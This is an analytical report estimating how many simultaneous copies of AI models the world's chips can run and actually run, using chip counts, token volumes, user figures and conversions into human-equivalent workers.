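The chips and the model are the same in every row, yet the number of copies varies by a factor of 40. Most of this variation comes from counting only the tokens the model writes. Every answer is 1,000 tokens long, so with a longer prompt the chips process more input for the same output. As the prompt grows from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, the total text the chips process falls by only 13%, while the number of copies falls by 70%.

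At 128,000 tokens, looking back over earlier text adds a lot of computation. The prompt is 16 times as long as the shortest one, so each request needs about 256 times as much of that arithmetic, and the chips process only about a third as much text in the same time.

Epoch AI measures speed over the whole request, so a copy in this table may still be processing its prompt. Counting every 10 tokens a second as one copy, as Davidson did, would make all three counts 3.5 times as large and raise the highest to 2 billion.

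Some of the chips in the count were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 total about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were operating if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Blackwell chips were among the newest, so a higher share of them was probably not yet installed. But the GB200 and GB300 make up only about 40% of the computing power sold, and the 570 million leaves out Nvidia's older chips and all chips made by Google, Amazon and AMD.

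### Agents that reuse what they have read

The calculation treats each request as a single exchange, with a prompt the machine has not processed before. That is reasonable for someone who pastes a document into a chatbot and asks one question. But NVIDIA describes a single agent task as a chain of dozens to hundreds of calls to the model, each passing on a longer context. Most of that context is text from earlier calls, and if the machine has kept its stored record of that text, it only needs to process what is new.

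For *AgentX* (2026), Quilici, Shan and Ibarra of SemiAnalysis built a speed test from 393 recorded sessions in which the firm's staff used Claude Code. In its runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model of about 1.6 trillion parameters, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output, and one request in ten had more than 272,000 tokens of input. The machines could take more than 95% of the input from storage.

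Reusing stored text shifts the load from computation to memory, because a session's record takes up space even while the agent waits for a test to finish. On a server with eight Blackwell B300 chips, Quilici and colleagues ran 384 sessions at once and found 91% of the stored text still in the chips' fast memory. The sessions together held about 43 million tokens, or 112,000 each (arithmetic). On a server with B200 chips, which have less memory, that share fell to 73% with 196 sessions, and the machine fetched nearly 20% from slower memory.

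The B300 result is 48 sessions per chip, compared with 4 per chip in Epoch AI's calculation for 128,000-token prompts. DeepSeek V4 Pro is also the larger model, using 49 billion parameters per token to Kimi K2.6's 32 billion. The two results are not quite comparable, because some of the 384 sessions were probably waiting for a tool at any given moment, and none was guaranteed 35 tokens a second. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that 14 million copies is much too low an estimate for agents that reuse their context. The estimate is more accurate for long documents that the model reads from scratch.

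Another test supports the middle row of the table. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) measures how many agents a system can sustain at a set speed. The agents replay coding sessions with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the average request has about 27,000 tokens of input, and the system can reuse stored text. The technology site Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a result of 57.5 agents per GB300 chip, which is close to Epoch AI's calculation of about 50 copies per chip for prompts of 25,000 tokens.

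The two methods agree partly by luck, because reuse of stored text raises the measured number and the bigger model lowers it. Test speed also affects the number. Artificial Analysis tests at 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, and a result as high as 57.5 probably comes from the lowest speed. But the methods have different errors and still give results in the same range, so 170 million is the most useful of the three counts for agents doing ordinary programming work.

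In the same test, an H200, from Nvidia's previous generation (Hopper), sustained 1.4 agents, about one forty-first as many as a GB300. The GB300's rated arithmetic speed is only about 2.5 times as high. Some of the difference may come from preparation, since Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200. But a large model with long contexts also needs a lot of memory and fast links between chips, and the H100-equivalent measures neither.

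### One developer's share

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how many chips five developers owned or rented at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the most of the five, with an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the number of chips OpenAI had from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's fleet grew with the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling each year, then worked out how many of them that power would run. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million chips, which makes the estimate fairly solid.

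About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to running models for customers, and the rest to research and training. Half of 1.74 million H100-equivalents is 870,000, well above Epoch AI's earlier figure of 480,000 for about September 2025. Computing that grows fourfold a year would grow by a factor of about 1.4 in three months, which would explain part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from the different methods.

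Epoch AI counts each Blackwell chip as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the 3.4 million Blackwell chips equal 8.6 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's 870,000 H100-equivalents are about 10% of that total. Ten percent of the world's Blackwell output would run about 58 million copies with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 17 million with 25,000, or 1.4 million with 128,000.

(A quicker method gives the wrong answer. Epoch AI says OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI chips, and half of that is 5 to 7.5%. Applying this share to the 570 million copies would give 29 to 43 million, which is too low, because the 570 million covers only Blackwell chips while the share is of all chips.)

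The table applies the same conversion to the other developers, assuming that each also runs models on half of its chips. The H100-equivalents and intervals come from Epoch AI, and the numbers of copies are calculated from them.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (90% interval) | Copies, 8,000-token prompts | Copies, 25,000-token prompts | Copies, 128,000-token prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
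| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 58 million | 17 million | 1.4 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 53 million | 16 million | 1.3 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 40 million | 12 million | 1.0 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 33 million | 10 million | 0.8 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 20 million | 6 million | 0.5 million |

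The rows below OpenAI's are less certain. Anthropic's row starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure from a memo that OpenAI sent its investors about Anthropic, its rival. Reported cloud spending suggests a smaller fleet, since Anthropic's 2025 bill was 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo put its power at about 75% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI thinks the mismatch may be because Anthropic's spending came late in the year or because its Amazon and Google chips cost less. Anthropic also spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, so the half that the table assigns to running models is probably too high.

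For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI started with the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumed that 69% were installed, and assigned 46% of those to DeepMind. It says the 46% share involves significant guesswork. Meta does not disclose how it divides its chips between its AI lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI assumed a roughly even split. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) is the easiest to estimate, because most of its chips are in two data centres near Memphis that its parent company has described in some detail. Even so, the documentation gives a median of 635,000, while the announcement gives 615,000.

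All these counts assume that the chips run at full capacity. Epoch AI counts all the computing available to a developer as used, and does not estimate how much of it sits idle. Demand varies through the day, so a fleet that can run 17 million copies at the busiest hour will run fewer at other times.

The size of the model matters more. Kimi K2.6 is probably a good deal smaller than OpenAI's best models. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token, and guesses that OpenAI keeps half of its price as profit while Moonshot charges roughly what it costs to run Kimi. On those guesses, a GPT-5.5 token costs OpenAI 3.75 times as much to produce. If all of OpenAI's customer-serving chips ran GPT-5.5, dividing by 3.75 would reduce the estimates of 17 million and 58 million copies to about 4.6 million and 15 million. OpenAI runs a range of models, including small ones that cost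 much less per token than Kimi K2.6, so the total number of sessions could be higher than either figure while the number of copies of its best model is lower.

The mix of chips could cut the count further. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025. The H200, a Hopper chip, did poorly with agents, so a Hopper would run far fewer copies than you would expect from its H100-equivalents. But Blackwells made up about 63% of OpenAI's computing power, or 1.1 million H100-equivalents (arithmetic). That is more than the 870,000 used in the calculation, so OpenAI could have served its customers entirely from Blackwells and left the Hoppers to its researchers. Whether it did so is not public.

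OpenAI's power figures probably leave out the chips that run its models for Microsoft's cloud customers, which would make the count of copies too low. Epoch AI estimates that these chips equal up to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Since Microsoft uses them only to run models, they could increase OpenAI's total number of copies by half. Those copies use the same weights as OpenAI's own, so a count of one model's copies should include them.

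### How fast the capacity grows

All these figures are for December 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year. The arithmetic speed of the installed chips was growing at that rate and their memory bandwidth by a factor of 4.1 a year. Over time, the slower-growing of the two limits growth in capacity. At that rate, the 170 million copies with 25,000-token prompts would become about 580 million by the end of 2026 (170 million × 3.4).

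Newer figures fall on either side of this rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. These figures cover new chips, not the whole stock, but if sales keep growing at 2.5 times a year, the stock will eventually grow at about the same rate.

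A November finding in the same series put one-year growth at 2.6 times for total computing capacity and 4.6 times for capacity to run agents. The second figure uses a new index that, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, compares hardware by its memory and the communication between chips as well as by its arithmetic. These features separated the GB300 from the H200 in the agent test, so 4.6 is probably the better guide to how many agents the world can run. At that rate, the 170 million would grow to about 790 million in a year (arithmetic).

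The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's total. OpenAI's rose about four times a year in 2024 and 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about triple the 2025 amount. If OpenAI had four times as many chips by the end of 2026, still used half of them to run models, and its model stayed the size of Kimi K2.6, it could run about 70 million copies with 25,000-token prompts. Anthropic rented a SpaceX data centre with about 280,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, and its main Amazon site gained around 200,000 in the first half of the year. Those two additions alone would bring Anthropic to nearly 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

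A developer can outgrow the rest of the world only by taking a larger share of the chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing and grow by a third more than everyone else each year. They reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, the number of copies they can run grows only as fast as factories make chips, unless each copy comes to need less computing.

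All of these rates are also for a model of fixed size, but developers keep building bigger ones. Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Quilici and colleagues put in the same range as Anthropic's largest models. If the compute needed per token rises in proportion to the parameters, a developer that went from a model the size of K2.6 to one the size of K3 in a year, while its capacity grew 3.4-fold, could run only about 20% more copies than before.

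## How much the models are actually used

Installed chips limit how many copies of a model can run at once, but the number actually running depends on how much work people and programs send to it. AI companies publish some usage figures, such as tokens processed, weekly users and messages sent. They rarely publish the number of simultaneous sessions, so analysts have to estimate it from these figures.

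### Google's tokens

Google's products processed more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, according to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*. That was up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that, so volume grew about 50-fold in the first year and about 7-fold in the second.

Epoch AI estimates that Google's token volume has recently grown about tenfold a year, as has the volume of all providers together. But much of Google's growth came early. Its volume had reached 980 trillion tokens a month by July 2025, a figure Epoch AI used to check its estimate for GPT-5. Google's volume therefore doubled within two or three months of the 2025 conference, then grew by a factor of 3.3 over the next ten months, which works out to about fourfold a year.

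Traffic through the programming interfaces for Google's Gemini models has grown at a similar rate. It was 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, then rose to 10, 16, 22 and finally nearly 32 billion in October 2026, 4.6 times as much as a year earlier. Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave these figures with its quarterly results (Rijo 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

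Fourfold growth is much slower than tenfold and close to the rate at which the chips' capacity has been growing. A shortage of chips at Google may be part of the reason. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described the company as "supply constrained" in July, so its token counts measure what it managed to serve, which may be less than customers wanted.

### Users and messages at OpenAI and Anthropic

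OpenAI publishes user numbers more often than token counts. In December 2026, more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week and more than 100 million paid for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists earlier announcements of 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and just over 1 billion at the end of August 2026.

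Gemini's app also has more than a billion users, but Google counts them monthly, while ChatGPT's billion is a weekly count. A monthly count includes people who don't use the app every week, so ChatGPT has the larger user base. The gap in use may be narrowing, though. Rijo cites estimates from the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT's share of the prompts Americans sent to seven AI assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or its margins of error.

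ChatGPT handled 2.627 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year before. Epoch AI projected that growth forward three months to get about 4 billion a day by September 2025. With about 800 million weekly users that autumn, this comes to five messages a day per user, which seems reasonable. The same growth rate can't be projected much further, because another 15 months of it would give 36 billion messages a day in December 2026, or 30 per weekly user. If each user instead kept sending five a day, the total would be about 6 billion. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have had it, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

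Software built on OpenAI's models adds to this use. OpenAI's programming interface processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), up from 200 million in 2023, a keynote figure reported in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than programmers (Constellation Research, *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users*, 2026). Google's equivalent, Antigravity, had 2.4 million weekly users in July.

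Anthropic's disclosures are mostly about customers and money. Mediasat reports that Anthropic had about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, but doesn't say how many were businesses. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A large customer may have thousands of employees using Claude, or a single program that calls it all day, so the number of customers is a poor guide to the number of copies. Revenue is more useful because it can be converted into an approximate number of tokens.

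### From volume to copies

The step from volume to copies uses Little's law, a result about queues that the mathematician John Little proved in 1961. The average number of things in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long each one stays. If three customers enter a shop every minute and each stays ten minutes, the shop has 30 customers in it on average. Over a ten-hour day, 1,800 customers each spend ten minutes there, which is 18,000 customer-minutes, and spreading those over the day's 600 minutes gives 30. It makes no difference whether the customers come steadily or in bursts. For a language model, the law becomes:

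copies running now = requests per second × seconds each request lasts

Epoch AI projects 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, or about 46,300 a second. If the model writes 1,000 tokens per message at 35 tokens a second, each message takes 29 seconds and an average of about 1.3 million copies run at once. At 4,000 tokens, each message takes 114 seconds and the average rises to about 5.3 million. With 6 billion messages a day, the range would be 2 to 8 million. These estimates are calculated from Epoch AI's inputs.

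Epoch AI assumed 4,000 tokens per response, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer. In its 2026 calculation, Epoch AI cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where the average answer is about 800 tokens. At that length, ChatGPT's 4 billion messages would need about 1.1 million copies. OpenRouter's customers are not typical ChatGPT users, but most chat questions don't need a long answer either. The true number is probably closer to the lower end of the range, unless ChatGPT switches to its slower reasoning model for a large share of messages.

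The number of copies running at once also equals total output tokens per second divided by the speed of one copy, so message length isn't needed if total output is known. Epoch AI converts Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month into 1.2 billion a second and assumes eight input tokens for every output token, which leaves about 130 million output tokens a second. It also cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter across all providers, presumably including the Chinese ones. That is 5 billion a second, or about 560 million output tokens a second at the same ratio.

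The number of tokens Anthropic's models produce can be estimated from its revenue, which Mediasat puts at $17 billion for the latest quarter, or $185 million a day. Epoch AI calculated that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, along with 25 times as many input tokens, most of them at the discounted rate for cached text. At that price, Anthropic's revenue would buy 3.1 trillion output tokens a day, or 36 million a second. The real number is probably higher, because subscribers can get more tokens per dollar than list prices provide and some customers use cheaper models.

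The last two columns of the table are arithmetic from these figures.

| Service | Date of the volume | Output tokens per second | Copies running on average, at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 1,000 tokens per message | September 2025 (projected) | 46 million | 1.3 million |
| ChatGPT, 4,000 tokens per message | September 2025 (projected) | 185 million | 5.3 million |
| OpenAI's programming interface | October 2025 | 11 million | 0.3 million |
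| All Google products | May 2026 | 130 million | 4 million |
| Anthropic, estimated from revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | 36 million | 1 million |
| All providers | Early 2026 | 560 million | 16 million |

The figure for OpenAI's programming interface is based on the assumption that its 6 billion tokens a minute include input, with eight input tokens for each output token. It conflicts with the assumption in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that the interface added a quarter to ChatGPT's output. A quarter of ChatGPT's 185 million tokens a second is about 46 million, four times the figure in the table. The two would agree if ChatGPT wrote about 1,000 tokens per message, which is another reason to prefer the lower row.

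These figures are averages over the whole day. Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas during peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times, so usage in the busiest hours must be well above the average.

Sixteen million copies are about 3% of the 570 million that the world's Blackwell chips could run with prompts of a similar length. That is hard to reconcile with Pichai's complaint about supply, but the 570 million assumes that every chip was serving a model the size of Kimi K2.6, and many were being used for training. Google also rents its chips to other companies, and chips can be scarce at the busiest hour but idle at night.

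### Input and output

Google's total includes both the text its models read and the text they write, but only the written text can be used to estimate how many copies are producing output. The ratio of eight input tokens to one output token came from general traffic on OpenRouter, where the average request has about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. Epoch AI uses 25 to one for programming agents and 128 to one for very long sessions. Some of Google's requests, such as short search queries, might have much less input. The table shows how many copies the same totals imply at each ratio, again at 35 tokens a second. The ratio of three to one is invented to represent short requests.

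| Input tokens for each output token | Google, 1.2 billion tokens a second | All providers, 5 billion tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.6 million copies | 36 million copies |
| 8 | 3.8 million | 16 million |
| 25 | 1.3 million | 5.5 million |
| 128 | 0.3 million | 1.1 million |

A change in the ratio of input to output tokens can matter more than a year of growth in total tokens. Suppose a company's traffic moves from chat, at eight to one, to agents, at 25 to one, while its total tokens triple. The number of copies producing output would rise by only about 4%. Token totals have grown partly because agents pass their whole context back to the model at every step, so this growth probably overstates how fast the number of copies has grown.

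Pichai describes tokens as the units of data that Google's models process, which suggests that the total also covers images, video and sound. Google's users have generated more than 50 billion images with one of its image models, and ChatGPT's users create 1.5 billion images a week, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. A speed of 35 tokens a second means little for an image model, so the number of copies in the table is best read as an upper limit on text sessions at each ratio.

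### Small models do much of the work

Each of these totals covers more than one model. Google runs small, cheap versions of Gemini called Flash and Flash-Lite alongside its larger ones, and Pichai called Flash the company's "workhorse" in July 2026. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* (2026) concludes that a top model probably matters much less for Google's everyday services than for its race towards AGI. Since 9 October, people with free Gemini accounts have had only Flash-Lite. Rijo adds that consumers need a paid plan to use Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released that month.

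Google does not break its total down by model, but the average Gemini user is almost certainly talking to a small one. If a tenth of Google's output came from its best model, which is only an illustrative guess, 400,000 of the 4 million copies would be running that model. Epoch AI notes the same limitation in its own comparison of supply and demand, because nobody outside the companies knows the average size of the models behind the totals. About one in twelve ChatGPT users pays, and OpenAI's split between models probably follows the split between paying and free users to some extent, because a model that costs more to run is harder to offer for free.

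Small models also generate tokens faster. Pichai said in May that Gemini 3.5 Flash produces tokens four times as fast as other leading models. If every copy generated 140 tokens a second instead of 35, Google would need about 1 million copies to produce its whole output instead of 4 million.

Google also replaces these models quickly. It announced Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 and Gemini 3.6 Flash in July, so a year's traffic to "Flash" covers several sets of weights.

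### Summaries that nobody asked for

Google's most widely seen AI product is AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results. They had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, while 900 million people used the Gemini app. People choose to open the app, but someone searching for a pharmacy's opening hours gets a summary without asking for one, and Google presumably counts them as a user whether or not they read it.

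Google is combining AI Overviews, its conversational AI Mode and ordinary Search into a single service, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. After that, roughly as many people will use Google's AI as use Google.

Google has not published how much of its token total comes from these summaries, but they could account for a large share. In May its programming interfaces handled 19 billion tokens a minute, about 830 trillion a month, and its internal developer tools handled more than 3 trillion a day, about 90 trillion a month. Assuming the two don't overlap, they add up to less than 30% of the 3.2 quadrillion monthly total. The other 70% or so is spread across Search, the Gemini app and Google's other products that use a model.

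A product can reach billions of people with few copies running. If each of the 2.5 billion users of AI Overviews saw one 300-token summary a day, the model would have to write 8.7 million tokens a second, which 250,000 copies could do at 35 tokens a second each. ChatGPT reaches half as many people but needs at least four times as many copies, because its users ask for longer answers and ask more often. The length and number of summaries are invented, but every user would have to see ten a day for AI Overviews to need 2.5 million copies.

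Adam Fry, who leads the consumer version of ChatGPT at OpenAI, said in autumn 2026 that it handles about one search-like query for every five on Google. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI counts each question that sets off a web search, so one conversation can add several to the total. OpenAI did not say which figure for Google it used, or for what period. Ahrefs, a search-marketing firm, estimated from mid-2025 data that the ratio was about 12% for the kinds of queries people used to type into a search engine.

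### Agents inside the AI companies

Agents that write software for a company's own staff are easier to count, because the company runs both the agents and the machines. The clearest direct count is of about 30,000 agents running on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. That is about three for every person employed by the leading AI companies in 2025, when Epoch AI put their combined staff at around 10,000.

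Token counts from Meta and Google give figures of about the same size. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. At 25 input tokens for each output token, that is about 890,000 output tokens a second, or 25,000 copies writing around the clock. If employees used the models only during a 40-hour week, that would be a little over one copy per employee during working hours. Google's internal developer tools were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day in May 2026, up from half a trillion in March, and the same method gives about 38,000 copies. Many of those were probably Gemini 3.5 Flash, and if all of them ran at four times the speed, there would be about 10,000. These copy counts are calculated from token totals and leave out agents that are waiting for a tool, which Anthropic's 30,000 includes.

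Individual programmers can use far more than these averages. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. One copy writing 35 tokens a second would need about 40 hours to produce that many, so an engineer who spends the whole allowance keeps between one and two copies writing day and night. Epoch AI also estimates that if every programmer who uses AI daily worked at somewhere between Meta's average and Apple's limit, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that is between about 6 million and more than 100 million copies. The upper figure assumes that all of these programmers spend $300 a day and use Kimi K2.6, whose tokens are cheaper.

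Little's law also gives an estimate of how many coding agents are running outside the companies, if one guesses how long each user's agents run. If each of Codex's 5 million weekly users kept one session open for ten hours a week, about 300,000 sessions would be open on average. At 40 hours a week, the average would be 1.2 million.

### Counts of agents that customers have deployed

A vendor's count of agents that its customers have "deployed" is much weaker evidence. Such an agent is usually a saved set-up, with instructions and permission to use certain tools, and it can sit in a customer's account for months without running. One set-up can also run as thousands of copies on a busy day. The vendor has an incentive to report the larger number, and customers seldom report deleting agents they tried once. Download counts are weaker still. Google's kit for building agents had nearly 70 million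 downloads by July 2026, but a developer's automated systems may download it every time they rebuild a program.

Always-on agents make the difference larger. OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots in September 2026. A dot watches a user's email and calendar without being asked, and has its own cloud computer for web tasks. Mediasat reports that dots are on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI could therefore truthfully announce a very large number of deployed agents, including many that belong to employees who have never looked at them.

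Most of those dots would be idle at any given moment. As a made-up example, suppose a dot checks its user's messages 20 times a day and writes 2,000 tokens each time, most of them reasoning. It would write 40,000 tokens a day, which takes about 19 minutes at 35 tokens a second. A million such dots would average about 13,000 copies running at once.

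## Converting tokens into human-equivalent workers

If a million dots keep 13,000 copies busy on average, it still isn't clear how many office workers could do the same work. A person works about eight hours a day and thinks at a fairly steady pace. A copy can write all night, faster than anyone speaks, but it may need thousands of tokens to reason through something an experienced clerk does by habit, or spend an hour on an approach that doesn't work. To convert copies into workers, analysts have to decide how much output equals one person's day, and they have used three measures.

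One is thinking speed, the 380 words a minute that add up to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day.

Another method is to count the tokens a model uses on tasks that people have been timed on. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and gave the same tasks to models. Those tests are the source of the estimate that GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of human work, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

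The last is brain compute, which takes Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the computing power of one person and ignores tokens altogether.

The table applies all three to one copy of GPT-5 writing 35 tokens a second day and night, or about 3 million tokens a day. The figures in the last column are calculated.

| Yardstick | What counts as one person | Workers per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens a day | 13 |
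| Task cost | 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 0.4 to 4 |
| Brain compute | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 0.004 to 0.02 |

By thinking speed, one copy does the work of 13 people. By brain compute, it takes at least 50 copies to match one.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI used all three yardsticks to ask how many digital workers OpenAI could run, counting only tasks that its models could already do. It first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 could produce in a day, by two routes:

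- OpenAI's chips for running models could do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, if they reach only 5 to 30% of their rated speed. At Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5's FLOP per token, that is enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens.
- ChatGPT's 4 billion daily messages, at 4,000 tokens each plus a quarter more for the programming interface, come to 20 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI combined two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by 240,000 tokens per worker per day, a figure based on human thinking speed, gives about 80 million workers. Dividing it by 800,000 to 8 million, the number of tokens needed to do a worker's daily tasks, gives 2.4 to 24 million. From these results, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

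The median is close to the estimate from task cost alone. The geometric midpoint of the task-cost range works out to about 7.6 million, and the geometric midpoint between that and 80 million is about 25 million. Thinking speed therefore raises the top of the interval more than it moves the median.

The estimate of 19 trillion tokens may also be too high. Epoch AI checked it against the 35 trillion tokens a day that Google reported for July 2025, but if there were eight input tokens for each output token, only about 4 trillion of those were output. If ChatGPT's messages averaged 1,000 tokens, as the usage evidence suggests, OpenAI's output was about 5 trillion tokens a day. That would reduce the estimated number of workers to 21 million by thinking speed, or 0.6 to 6 million by task cost (arithmetic).

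For brain compute, Epoch AI divided 10²⁵ FLOP a day by the 8.6×10¹⁹ FLOP that a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in 24 hours. This gives about 116,000 workers, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 60 times as large as 116,000. A factor of 500 would need an estimate of about 58 million, much closer to the 80 million from thinking speed. Counting only an eight-hour workday would triple the brain-based number to about 350,000 and shrink the gap with 7 million to a factor of 20.

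Counting workers by brain compute gives such low numbers because GPT-5 uses far fewer FLOP per token than a brain supposedly uses in the time it takes to think one. GPT-5 needs between 2.4×10¹⁶ and 1.4×10¹⁷ FLOP to write 240,000 tokens, which is 200 to 1,200 times less than a brain would use in eight hours. If OpenAI doubled the useful work GPT-5 did with each FLOP, the brain-based count would stay the same, so it is a poor measure for a model people can already test. It is more useful for projections like Karnofsky's, where nobody yet knows how much compute the model will need.

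### The same conversion for Google

Google's output of about 130 million tokens a second in May 2026 comes to 11.2 trillion a day. That is equivalent to about 47 million workers by thinking speed, or 1.4 to 14 million by task cost. All providers together produce 560 million tokens a second, equivalent to about 200 million workers by thinking speed, or 6 to 60 million by task cost (all calculated).

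Google's numbers are harder to interpret than OpenAI's. METR's tasks were software problems, and GPT-5 was one of the strongest models of its time. Much of Google's output, by contrast, comes from small models, and it probably includes many search summaries that nobody would have hired a person to write.

### How many tokens make a day's work

Changing Google's ratio of input to output from 3:1 to 25:1 divides the number of workers by 6.5. The choice of human speed matters a little more. Typing at 52 words a minute comes to 33,000 tokens in a working day, and reading at 238 words a minute comes to 152,000. Aschenbrenner allowed 48,000 and Davidson 288,000. Dean's forecast used a human pace of 10 words a second, which comes to 384,000. Depending on the speed chosen, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens equal between 50 million and 570 million people (arithmetic).

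These benchmarks all treat a model token as equal to a token of human thought. Epoch AI gives the example of translation, which GPT-5 does with far fewer tokens than a person would need at thinking speed. On a hard programming problem, the model may need many times more tokens than a person. The number of tokens per hour of human work therefore has to come from tests, and test results differ by much more than a factor of ten.

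Part of the disagreement comes from how much testers let a model spend. In a July 2026 post on measuring ability, METR (2026) describes a model's score as a function of expenditure, s(x). Testers usually raise the token limit until the score stops improving and report that plateau. They can instead fix a target score and find the smallest expenditure that reaches it, x = s⁻¹(target). A worker count should use this expenditure, which can be far below the expenditure at the plateau because the last few points of score are often the most expensive.

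The philosopher Toby Ord estimated from METR's chart of performance against cost that GPT-5's work costs about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At the $10 per million output tokens that Epoch AI used for GPT-5, those prices work out to 1.3 million and 12 million tokens per hour of human work, ignoring input costs. The lower figure is just above the top of Epoch AI's range, and the higher one is twelve times the top.

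Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that Ord's method greatly overestimates hourly costs. It priced the tokens that models used on METR's tasks and divided by what a person would have cost on the same task. This ratio did not rise from one model to the next. Redwood Research's approach seems better for counting workers because it starts from the tokens a model used on each task. Ord's reading is still a useful warning that extra spending achieves little on tasks at the edge of a model's ability.

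Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, in which agents used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens per eight-hour run. A run cost about $123, compared with about $1,855 for a human expert. An agent did not necessarily finish a working day's worth of research in those eight hours.

A more recent case is much more favourable to the models. According to One Useful Thing's *The Twilight of the Chatbots*, Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.7 work alone for 14 hours on a software package that would take engineers 2 to 17 weeks, at a cost of $251 in tokens. At Epoch AI's price mix for that model, $251 buys about 4.2 million output tokens, or 6,000 to 52,000 for each of the 80 to 680 hours the engineers would need. At its usual speed, the model could write only about 2 million tokens in a single 14-hour session, so the true figures may be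 half as large. This is one successful project, so it shows how cheap the work can be when things go well.

The table uses these results to convert Google's 11.2 trillion tokens a day into workers. It also includes the "digital employee" from 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), who produces 57.6 million tokens a month. All the worker counts are calculated rather than observed.

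| Basis | Output tokens for one person's day | Workers matching Google's output |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 on one software package | 49,000 to 420,000 | 27 to 230 million |
| Thinking speed | 240,000 | 47 million |
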